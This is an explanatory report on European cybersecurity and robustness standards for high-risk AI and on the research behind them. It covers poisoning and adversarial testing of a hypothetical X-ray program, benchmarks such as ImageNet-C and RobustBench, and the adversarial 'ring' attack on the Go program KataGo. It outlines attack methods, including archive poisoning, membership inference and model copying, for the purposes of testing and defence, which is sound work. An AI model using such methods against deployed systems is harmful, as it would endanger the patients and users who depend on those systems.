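CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), better known as prEN 18282, is a draft standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It supports paragraph 5 of Article 15 and has the provider work from circumstances to vulnerabilities, threats, risks and finally measures, with a separate clause for each step.

For the hypothetical program that reads X-rays, the provider starts with the program's circumstances, including the assets that need protection. In this example, the program runs on a hospital network and retrains every month on images from the hospital's archive. One vulnerability is that the retraining accepts any image in the archive, whoever put it there. The matching threat is an intruder who adds images with false labels. The provider then estimates the risk, which the draft defines as a combination of the size of the loss and the probability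 of the incident. If the provider decides the risk is too high to accept, it picks a measure, such as having every scanner sign its images digitally.

The chain also determines which threats the provider can leave out. If the program never retrained, false labels in the archive could not reach the model, and the provider could drop that threat. Two companies that follow the draft correctly may therefore test against quite different attacks.

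The draft takes its five attack classes from Article 15: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each class it has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time so the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. The draft gives generative AI, including large language models, about a page with no such breakdown. This looks thin, given that outsiders can attack these systems in plain English.

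Some of the definitions broaden the classes. Data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a system looks up while in use, even if it is never trained on them. An adversarial example is defined as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, with no mention of an attacker. Read literally, this covers an X-ray with faint grain from an ageing detector, if the grain makes the program miss a fracture. The ISO/IEC draft on neural networks covers only changes designed to cause an error.

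The draft also covers organisational solutions, although paragraph 5 of Article 15 mentions only technical ones. A radiologist's second look at doubtful images might therefore count as a security measure. But the draft lists its organisational controls in an annex that contains only recommendations.

prEN 18282 does not cover conventional cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC state that the usual requirements for servers and networks still apply, but leave them to other standards. A provider could therefore follow every clause of prEN 18282 and still have a default password on the server. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, refers providers to ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard on managing information security, and the related ISO/IEC 27017.

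### The security tests in Clause 11

Clause 11 of prEN 18282 covers verification and testing. Its first public heading is "life cycle triggers", presumably the events after which a provider must test again. Retraining and a change of supplier are likely examples.

To test poisoning resistance, a tester could plant a few dozen mislabelled X-rays in the archive and see whether the provider's checks catch them, and how much the retrained model changes if they don't. To test confidentiality, the tester could try to work out from the program's answers whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data. This is membership inference, one of the attacks the draft lists under confidentiality.

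Adversarial testing has the most detailed headings. The provider has to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and decide what to assume the attacker knows. Those assumptions can greatly change the result, since an attacker with a copy of the model can find a harmful change to an image much more easily.

Another heading, "model or algorithm exploitation testing", seems to correspond to the Act's unclear term "model flaws". If so, the drafters take the term to mean exploitable flaws, much as Nolte and colleagues do.

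The last type is composite and red-team testing. An intruder might send the X-ray program thousands of images, use its answers to build a rough copy, and then use the copy to compute adversarial X-rays. A confidentiality test alone would cover only the copying, and an adversarial test that assumed the attacker had no copy would miss the adversarial X-rays computed with it.

Clause 11 ends with acceptance criteria. They share a page with exploitation testing, red-team testing and the start of the next clause, so they can hardly contain limits for particular products. An earlier clause covers risk acceptance, and a system probably passes when the provider can justify the remaining risk. The draft's introduction also allows the provider to use an alternative where a technique is not "reasonably attainable" and justify it in the technical documentation.

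A report by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) on security testing of AI is more definite about single tests. As Mavroyiannos and colleagues summarise it, a test case passes if it detects no vulnerability and fails if it detects one. Separate adequacy criteria determine when testing stops. A security tester needs these criteria because there is always another attack to try, whereas a robustness tester can choose the sample size in advance.

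### Robustness becomes a separate part

The plan for robustness has changed more than once. StandICT.eu describes a single "AI trustworthiness framework" that was to cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. DIN, the German standards body, lists a Part 2 on accuracy and robustness in its May 2025 project record, *AI trustworthiness framework*. The comment period for that version closed in January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2025).

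The committee has since put accuracy and robustness in separate parts. In CEN-CENELEC's newer listings of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 2 covers transparency and Part 4 covers only accuracy. Robustness is Part 5, prEN 18229-5, which DIN lists as a project begun on 4 August 2026. Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, is responsible for Part 5, while Working Group 5 writes the cybersecurity standard.

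Some references to Part 2 are out of date. DIN still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", although the description under that title is of a standard on transparency. AESIA's guide to robustness names Part 2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, so a provider who followed that reference would now find the wrong document.

Keeping accuracy and robustness together made sense because most robustness tests compare accuracy under good and bad conditions, which requires the same metric and comparable test data. With two documents, the drafters will have to make sure that Part 5 measures drops in accuracy from the same baseline that Part 4 defines.

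Part 5 is also very late. The work proposal for prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard, refers to the March 2024 text of the AI Act, so that standard will have taken up to 34 months if it appears in January 2027 as forecast. At that pace, counting from August 2026, Part 5 would appear in June 2029, after Article 15 has begun to apply to every high-risk system. The drafters will probably work faster because they can reuse text from the joint version, but they have only 16 months from August 2026 until Article 15 starts to apply in December 2027.

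### What ISO/IEC already provide

Until Part 5 exists, the most detailed guidance on robustness is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. CEN-CENELEC adopted Part 1, an overview, in December 2023. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Part 1 distinguishes statistical and formal methods from empirical ones, which rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Adoption didn't make Part 1 a harmonised standard, so a provider who follows it gains no legal presumption of conformity.

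Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods. They require an exact statement of how the system should respond to a change, and the simplest such statement is stability. With $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted changes, the model is stable at $x$ if

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\Delta.$$

A formal method tries to prove that the system's answer stays the same for all the input changes being tested. A statistical method samples some of those changes and counts how often the answer differs.

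Stability would be too strict for a program that estimates a patient's bone density, since a slightly different image may justify a slightly different number. Sensitivity allows the output to move within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\delta\in\Delta.$$

Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is the draft on statistical methods. Besides stability and sensitivity, it covers two properties that a tester cannot judge from single answers. One of them, relevance, concerns which parts of an input influence the output. An X-ray program that relied on the hospital's stamp in the corner of the image would do badly on relevance, even if its answers were right. ISO/IEC warn that people have to interpret these results, so the assessment is partly subjective.

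Reachability concerns systems that act repeatedly, such as a drone whose small steering errors add up until it hits a fence. A tester has to run whole sequences of actions, and a random selection may miss the few that end badly. ISO/IEC therefore advise using statistics to test reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small and the tester can run enough sequences.

ISO/IEC recommend two of the measures in Part 3 only for comparing models, not for deciding whether a model passes or fails. One estimates the smallest change that would alter a model's decision, and the other measures how strongly the model's output space curves. ISO/IEC also suggest that consistently low entropy, meaning that the model spreads little probability over alternative answers, is a sign of greater robustness. This is weak evidence of robustness against attackers, because a model can be very confident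 about a wrong answer.

### A robustness assessment from start to finish

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a test procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. The partners have used it on tasks including weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the results are confidential. The following example, with invented figures, shows how the procedure could be combined with the ISO/IEC draft for the X-ray program.

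The provider first sets the task, which is to mark fractures, and the metric, which is recall, the share of all fractures that the program finds. It uses recall because a doctor can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a fracture that the program missed. On 1,000 clean images with fractures, the program finds 975, so the baseline recall is 97.5%.

Next, the provider chooses the disturbances. ISO/IEC recommend identifying them by breaking down the intended use. Old detectors produce grain, restless patients produce blur, and a damaged sensor leaves lines missing. The Confiance.ai tools can imitate all three. Later, hospitals may report failures that reveal unlisted disturbances, which the provider adds for the next assessment. The provider also needs to state how strong each disturbance is, since "robust to grain" doesn't specify how much grain.

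Under the ISO/IEC draft, the provider must also set a tolerance before the assessment and justify it in writing. For example, it might allow recall to fall by at most 2 percentage points at the grain level of a ten-year-old detector.

For the test, the provider adds the grain to copies of the 1,000 images. Each copy differs from its original only in the grain, and ISO/IEC call the two a minimal pair. Images from a real ten-year-old detector would be more realistic, but they would show other patients, so the provider couldn't be sure that a difference in results came from the grain. The program finds 950 fractures in the grainy copies, a recall of 95.0%.

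The drop is 2.5 points, so the program fails. If it had failed by a wide margin, Awadid and Robert would stop and report the result. After a narrow failure, the tester can weaken the disturbance until the program passes. At half the grain, the program might find 967 fractures, a drop of 0.8 points. The provider then knows more about the program's limits and can truthfully claim robustness to that level of grain. But the program still doesn't meet the original requirement, and a hospital with ten-year-old detectors needs to know that.

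The sample size matters as well. Suppose that with the grain the program misses $b=28$ fractures it had found before, and finds $c=3$ that it had missed. For $n=1{,}000$ pairs, the standard error of the drop is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}\approx 0.0055,$$

or 0.55 percentage points. The 95% interval for the true drop therefore runs from about 1.4 to 3.6 points, on both sides of the 2-point limit. The test can't really tell whether the program meets the requirement. The pass rule in the ISO/IEC draft compares the measured drop with the limit and doesn't mention a margin of error, so a provider could pass by luck, or repeat the test on fresh samples until it does.

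An average can also hide poor results on one part of the intended domain. For example, the program might lose almost nothing on wrists but 8 points on ribs. ISO/IEC therefore require testers to compare the result for each part with its own limit. They also require tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances, because a program that handles grain and blur separately may fail when an image has both.

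### How the two procedures compare

| | Robustness (ISO/IEC draft, Part 3) | Cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The intended domain and the disturbances likely in it | Circumstances, assets, vulnerabilities and threats |
| Test inputs | Data that show the disturbance, sampled or produced by machine | Attacks chosen as relevant, with assumptions about the attacker's knowledge |
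| Evidence | A measured drop, failure rate or probability, and a record of the datasets | A record of vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests |
| Pass rule | The result is below a limit set beforehand | Acceptance criteria, probably tied to the risk the provider accepts |

Both procedures cover adversarial examples. Under the ISO/IEC procedure, a tester measures the error rate under the largest permitted change to the input, and can do so without specifying an attacker. prEN 18282 requires the tester to consider which attacks are relevant and what the attacker knows. A tester could use one experiment for both procedures by recording the size of the change, the attack method and the attacker's assumed knowledge. If two teams ran the experiment separately, each might leave out details that only the other team's document required.

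Outsiders can check the evidence for a robustness claim more easily than the evidence for a security claim. Anyone with the model and the data can repeat a robustness measurement, whereas a security file depends on whether the provider thought of the right threats. If nobody considered an intruder in the image archive, the file may be misleading even though every recorded test is sound. Robustness testing has the same weakness one step earlier, because the list of disturbances to test may omit some that matter.

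### How much a general standard can settle

Neither draft specifies how many fractures X-ray software may miss. This lack of detail is Tamponi and colleagues' main complaint about general standards, which apply to all sectors. They fear that such standards give providers so much room for interpretation that compliance becomes superficial. They point out that the Commission's request calls for verifiable specifications and, at a minimum, a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

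"Robustness Across the AI Life Cycle and Its Relation to Cybersecurity Testing" compares two published studies of programs that detect disease in medical images to show how much depends on context. The first study, on kidney cancer, tested its program with six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The second, on tuberculosis, trained its program on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on American ones. Both used the same performance measure and the same general type of neural network, but the first focused on attacks and the second on a change of population. A standard that only required "relevant" disturbances could allow either kind of test for either program.

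Tamponi and colleagues propose two layers of standards. General standards would keep the shared principles and terms, while each sector would have its own standard with a catalogue of disturbances, their causes and possible remedies, arranged by life-cycle stage. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods between official updates.

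According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission's Joint Research Centre favours general standards, with a small number of requirements for all sectors and additions for single sectors only where strictly necessary. The centre also expects these general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. That advantage is considerable because the committee has not yet drafted even one part on robustness alone, and dozens of sector standards could take many years.

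The ISO/IEC draft supports Tamponi and colleagues on numerical limits, since it leaves providers to derive each limit from the task, the domain and existing good practice. But providers must also justify their choices in writing, which at least gives an assessor something to dispute. General standards probably suit cybersecurity better than robustness. The method for computing an adversarial example is much the same for an X-ray as for a road sign, but the disturbances in a robustness test depend on the sector. Data on the grain in images from an old X-ray detector would not help a carmaker test for fog. If the committee can produce only a few sector documents, the most useful would be lists of disturbances and limits for robustness.

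Somebody independent would need to vet the tests suggested for the proposed repository, because providers would have an incentive to suggest ones that their products pass. Outsiders already find it hard to follow the standards, because copyright restricts access to the texts. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

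### A baseline for AI security, and where each document stands

ETSI has already finished one European standard on AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), numbered EN 304 223. It treats AI security as a branch of cybersecurity and exempts systems that academics build only for research. The draft released for comment in September 2025 was 16 pages long. According to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, organisations must treat a major update as a significant change and reassess their security measures. At the end of a system's life, they must dispose of models and data securely or transfer them safely.

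In Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, says EN 304 223 lets organisations have "full confidence" in their AI systems. prEN 18282 is more cautious and states that its measures don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. EN 304 223 can give a provider a sensible baseline of precautions, but it doesn't measure how many fractures an X-ray program misses as a detector ages.

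| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | AI cybersecurity | Draft, in public enquiry from May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness methods | Published in 2021, adopted in Europe in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | Published in 2023 |
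| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft, still under development |
| EN 304 223 | Baseline AI security | Published |

The January forecast for prEN 18282 looks optimistic. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft out for enquiry more than eight months after the 27 August 2025 deadline, and their catalogue still lists it at that stage. Even after publication, providers would gain the legal presumption only once the EU's Official Journal cited the standard. None of the six documents gives them that presumption yet.

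## Image classifiers and a Go program: tests under noise and under attack

The draft standards let providers choose which disturbances and attacks to test. How much that choice matters depends on whether a model that passes one robustness test usually passes the others. Researchers have studied this question most closely with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, because they can apply noise and attacks to the same pictures and compare the results.

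### One benchmark for bad weather, another for attackers

The best-known test of natural robustness for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that imitate 15 common corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, and applied each at five strengths to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. This produced 3.75 million test images. Developers should not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a model performs under conditions that were not in its training data.

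Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an older network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%. But on clean images ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so progress on corrupted images had lagged behind progress on clean ones.

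*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, is the usual reference for robustness to attacks. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The attacker has a complete copy of the model and can change every colour value by up to 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%. The AutoAttack program runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model has classified correctly so far. The score, robust accuracy, is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks.

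ImageNet-C averages results over conditions, while RobustBench tests each image with the worst change its attacks can find. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0% under attack.

Attack scores are also less stable than corruption scores. The developers of one defence reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and when Croce and colleagues restarted one of its four attacks 30 times, it fell to 7.4%. They now flag results that look unreliable. They also exclude models that answer partly at random, because randomness can defeat standard attacks without making the model much safer. The leaderboard therefore offers no guidance on products that use randomness.

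### Training a model on attacks against itself

Most of the top models on RobustBench use adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and the rest of the notation as before, the developer looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

In practice, a computer alternates between the attacker's problem (the inner maximum) and the developer's (the outer minimum). It holds the weights fixed and searches, usually by projected gradient descent, for a small change to each training image that raises the loss. Then it holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A ten-step search adds ten passes through the network to every round of training, so the method takes a lot of computation.

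The result also depends on how good the search is. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes experiments on text classifiers, such as spam filters, in which the target was for a strong attack to succeed at most 10% of the time. No model of any size reached the target after training against a weaker attack that tries random words.

### Better in noise, worse in fog

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial training also helps with corruptions such as bad weather, as it should if robustness were a single quality. They trained the same network in four ways: with ordinary training, with random noise added to the images, with adversarial training, and with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image edits. They removed the brightness and contrast edits from AutoAugment because the benchmark, CIFAR-10-C,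 tests both. CIFAR-10-C is a version of ImageNet-C with smaller images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five corruption strengths, and mCE relative to the ordinary model.

| Training | Clean images | All corruptions | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 77.3 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 100 |
| With random noise | 93.7 | 82.9 | 92.3 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 98 |
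| Adversarial | 87.3 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 86.1 | 78.3 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 64 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise (the grain of a picture taken in poor light) by 15 points but lowered it in fog by 17. Training with random noise raised accuracy on shot noise even more but lowered it on contrast by 25 points. A carmaker that chose its model by a noise test would have chosen one of the two worst models for fog.

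Whether adversarial training made the network more robust overall depends on the score, and a provider could truthfully report the resulting model as either the most or the least robust of the four. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but the mCE got worse because it divides by the ordinary model's errors, which gives great weight to corruptions that model handled easily. For changes in brightness, for example, errors rose from 5% to 13%. The ISO/IEC draft uses the drop from clean performance, and by that measure the adversarially trained model is the best of the four. It loses only 6.3 points, against 10.8 for AutoAugment, partly because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with.

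Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies are fine detail. Random noise disturbs a lot of fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly disturb the gradual changes. A model trained on noisy pictures learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the gradual changes, which fog disturbs.

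They checked this by adding noise of a fixed total strength at different frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the two models trained on noise or attacks. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary model made more errors than the other two. Simply filtering out fine detail before the picture reached the network also hurt performance in fog and improved it with blur.

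The frequency explanation fails in one important case. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. If the explanation were right, accuracy in the thickest fog should have risen, but it fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can't learn to ignore low frequencies because natural pictures carry so much of their information there. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists frequency among several competing explanations and notes that large-scale tests have contradicted some of the explanations based on a model's biases. The measured losses in fog hold even if the frequency explanation is wrong.

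### Whether the two scores rise together

Croce and colleagues found that RobustBench models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on corrupted pictures and on pictures from other sources, which seems to contradict Yin's results. But they add that higher robust accuracy often came with higher clean accuracy. Better networks and more data can raise every score at once, so a comparison of good models with mediocre ones will show the scores rising together.

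In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models against attacks and on seven datasets of unusual images, including sketches, odd viewpoints and the ImageNet-C corruptions. For a given network design, adversarial training improved resistance to attack but worsened performance on most of those datasets. Training on more data beforehand improved performance on the unusual images.

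Later work mostly agrees. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025), adversarial training on ImageNet improved performance under attack by 25% but worsened clean error by 54% and performance on corrupted images by 23%. These appear to be relative changes. An improved version of the training reduced both losses but didn't eliminate them. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports exceptions to this trade-off when the attacks used in training are small.

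Changes made after training can also improve one kind of robustness while reducing another. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which storing a network's numbers less precisely made it more resistant to attacks but less resistant to natural corruptions. A developer who shrinks a model this way to fit a cheap chip and repeats only the attack test could therefore report an improvement and miss that the model performs worse in rain.

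Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a network's answers considerably steadier under small everyday changes to an image, such as tilting or brightening. Someone who tested the defence only against attacks would have rejected it without finding this benefit.

A good score under noise is weak evidence of a good score under attack, and vice versa. Of two versions of the same network, the one that scores better on one kind of test may score worse on the other.

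### What robustness costs in accuracy

The table above also shows that adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 96.3% to 87.3%. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable.

The argument that robustness and accuracy must conflict starts from patterns too faint for people to notice. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on pictures with everything but the finest detail removed. People could see almost nothing in these pictures, yet the networks still classified about half of them correctly. Such faint patterns do help identify what is in a picture, but an attacker can alter them without anyone noticing. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness and accuracy can conflict for certain kinds of data, and that Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to these useful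 but fragile patterns.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a program has to tell cats from dogs and can use 10,000 weak clues. Each clue is a number that varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs. A single clue gives the right answer only 51.2% of the time. For a cat, the sum of all 10,000 has an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so it is positive, and the program correct, with probability

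$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{300}{100}\right)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Now an attacker lowers every clue by 0.06. The change is tiny compared with the normal variation, but the cat's clues now look exactly like a dog's, and the program is right about 0.1% of the time. Suppose there is also one strong clue, such as the shape of the ears, which is right 90% of the time and which the attacker can't alter. A program that uses only the ears scores 90% with or without an attack. To reach 99.9% on clean pictures a program has to trust the weak clues, and then it fails under attack. No training method can avoid this choice.

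Those who disagree reply that photographs need not resemble this example. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran, who attributes the loss of accuracy to models that are too simple. A robust boundary between cats and dogs may be more complicated than a fragile one, and a larger model might learn it without losing accuracy. Other researchers have reduced the loss of accuracy by training on extra pictures. People also recognise photographs accurately without being fooled by these attacks, which suggests that photographs contain enough strong clues for accurate recognition.

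The evidence from large models is mixed. *LipNeXt* (2026) presents networks with up to billions of weights and a mathematical guarantee, for some pictures, that no small change to the picture can alter the network's answer. With extra training data, the networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures kept rising, but the share of pictures with a guaranteed correct answer fell.

Adversarial training substantially reduces current models' accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where he knew the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same design, the average loss on the four leaderboards ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The losses have shrunk over the years but not disappeared. Bunzel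 complains that most papers leave out the ordinary model's accuracy, so a buyer can't see how much was lost.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones right. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of clean pictures right, and presumably almost none under attack. If a share $q$ of all pictures comes from attackers, the two models do equally well when

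$$99.5(1-q)=93.6(1-q)+75.28q,$$

which gives $q\approx 7.3\%$. Below that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes. This counts every mistake as equally costly, which is wrong for a system where one successful attack could kill someone.

### Larger models have helped more with noise than with attacks

Natural robustness has improved a great deal since 2019. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) is a replacement for ImageNet-C, with six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on pictures from across the web. People used to outperform models on such tests, but the best models now match or beat the best human observers. Ordinary edits can still cause problems, however. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other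 programs to use. Edits such as JPEG compression and brighter colours changed those numbers enough to lower the accuracy of programs built on the models.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Ten times more data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2 percentage points on average, so going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower it by only 13.5 points. Making the model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4 points. But the "attacks" include the ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic drawings, and none of them searches for the worst change to each picture. The results are therefore better evidence of natural robustness than of robustness against a determined attacker.

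Under worst-case attacks, the best CIFAR-10 score rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison. Zimmerli and colleagues summarise a projection from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the score will level off near 90% as models and datasets grow. Part of the remaining gap comes from attacks that change a picture so much that people misread it too, so 100% would be the wrong goal.

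Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why attacks are so hard to stop. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. They considered the set of all pictures, including meaningless ones, that a standard network labels "cat" with over 90% confidence. They estimated that this set extends in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of cats. A set that large fills nearly the whole space, so a small change can always turn a picture of a truck into something the network calls a cat. CLIP, a model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, had the same problem. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets tended to resist attacks better, but this correlation doesn't prove that shrinking the sets would fix the problem.

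Even the robust networks don't classify pictures the way people do. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance but worse than other people's majority votes did. Reznik and Sipper conclude that developers should test robustness and agreement with people separately.

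### A strong Go program that loses to a weak player

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. A Go program's failures under attack can't be blamed on a lack of skill or on a conflict between accuracy and robustness, as an image classifier's might be. The best programs play far better than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and there is no basic conflict between playing well on average and resisting attack.

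*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of steps in this search, called visits, measures how much computation goes into the move. The researchers trained an opposing program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could get the copy's network evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's weights.

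The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training the opponent took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

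They trained a second opponent against this repaired version, using about 14% as much compute as was used to train KataGo. The opponent won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

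The opponent plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it exploits one weakness in KataGo's play. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned this strategy by studying the opponent's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

More search helps KataGo but doesn't solve the problem. At ten million visits the opponent still won 72% of 50 games, a sample small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 58% to 84%. At that setting KataGo needs over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so these win rates don't carry over to other kinds of system.

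### Each repair stopped the old attack only

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the old opponent won none of 50 games against the new network, even with KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

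In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued practice from ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

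| Defence | KataGo's search (visits per move) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

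The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. All the others were variants of the ring. The variants look almost the same to a human player, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over to the next. Since the transformer failed as well, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning through self-play. A program that plays only against itself rarely sees positions that neither side would choose, so millions of practice games can fail to expose a weakness that a deliberate search finds.

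The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing power, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program. They tested no version later than the May 2024 network.

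### Why a penetration test would not look for this

If a company ran KataGo on a website and hired penetration testers, they would try to steal accounts, take over the server or change the result of a game in the database. A player who wins with the ring trick does none of this. Every move is legal, the program runs as its developers wrote it, and the logs show an ordinary defeat. The test would cover ways to break into the system, not playing Go, which any visitor is allowed to do.

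The computing time might also put testers off. The second opponent took 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, or about nine months on eight. But the first took only 20.4 days, or less than three on eight. A client could have afforded the first attack if anyone had thought of ordering it, but it would also have needed people who know how to train Go programs.

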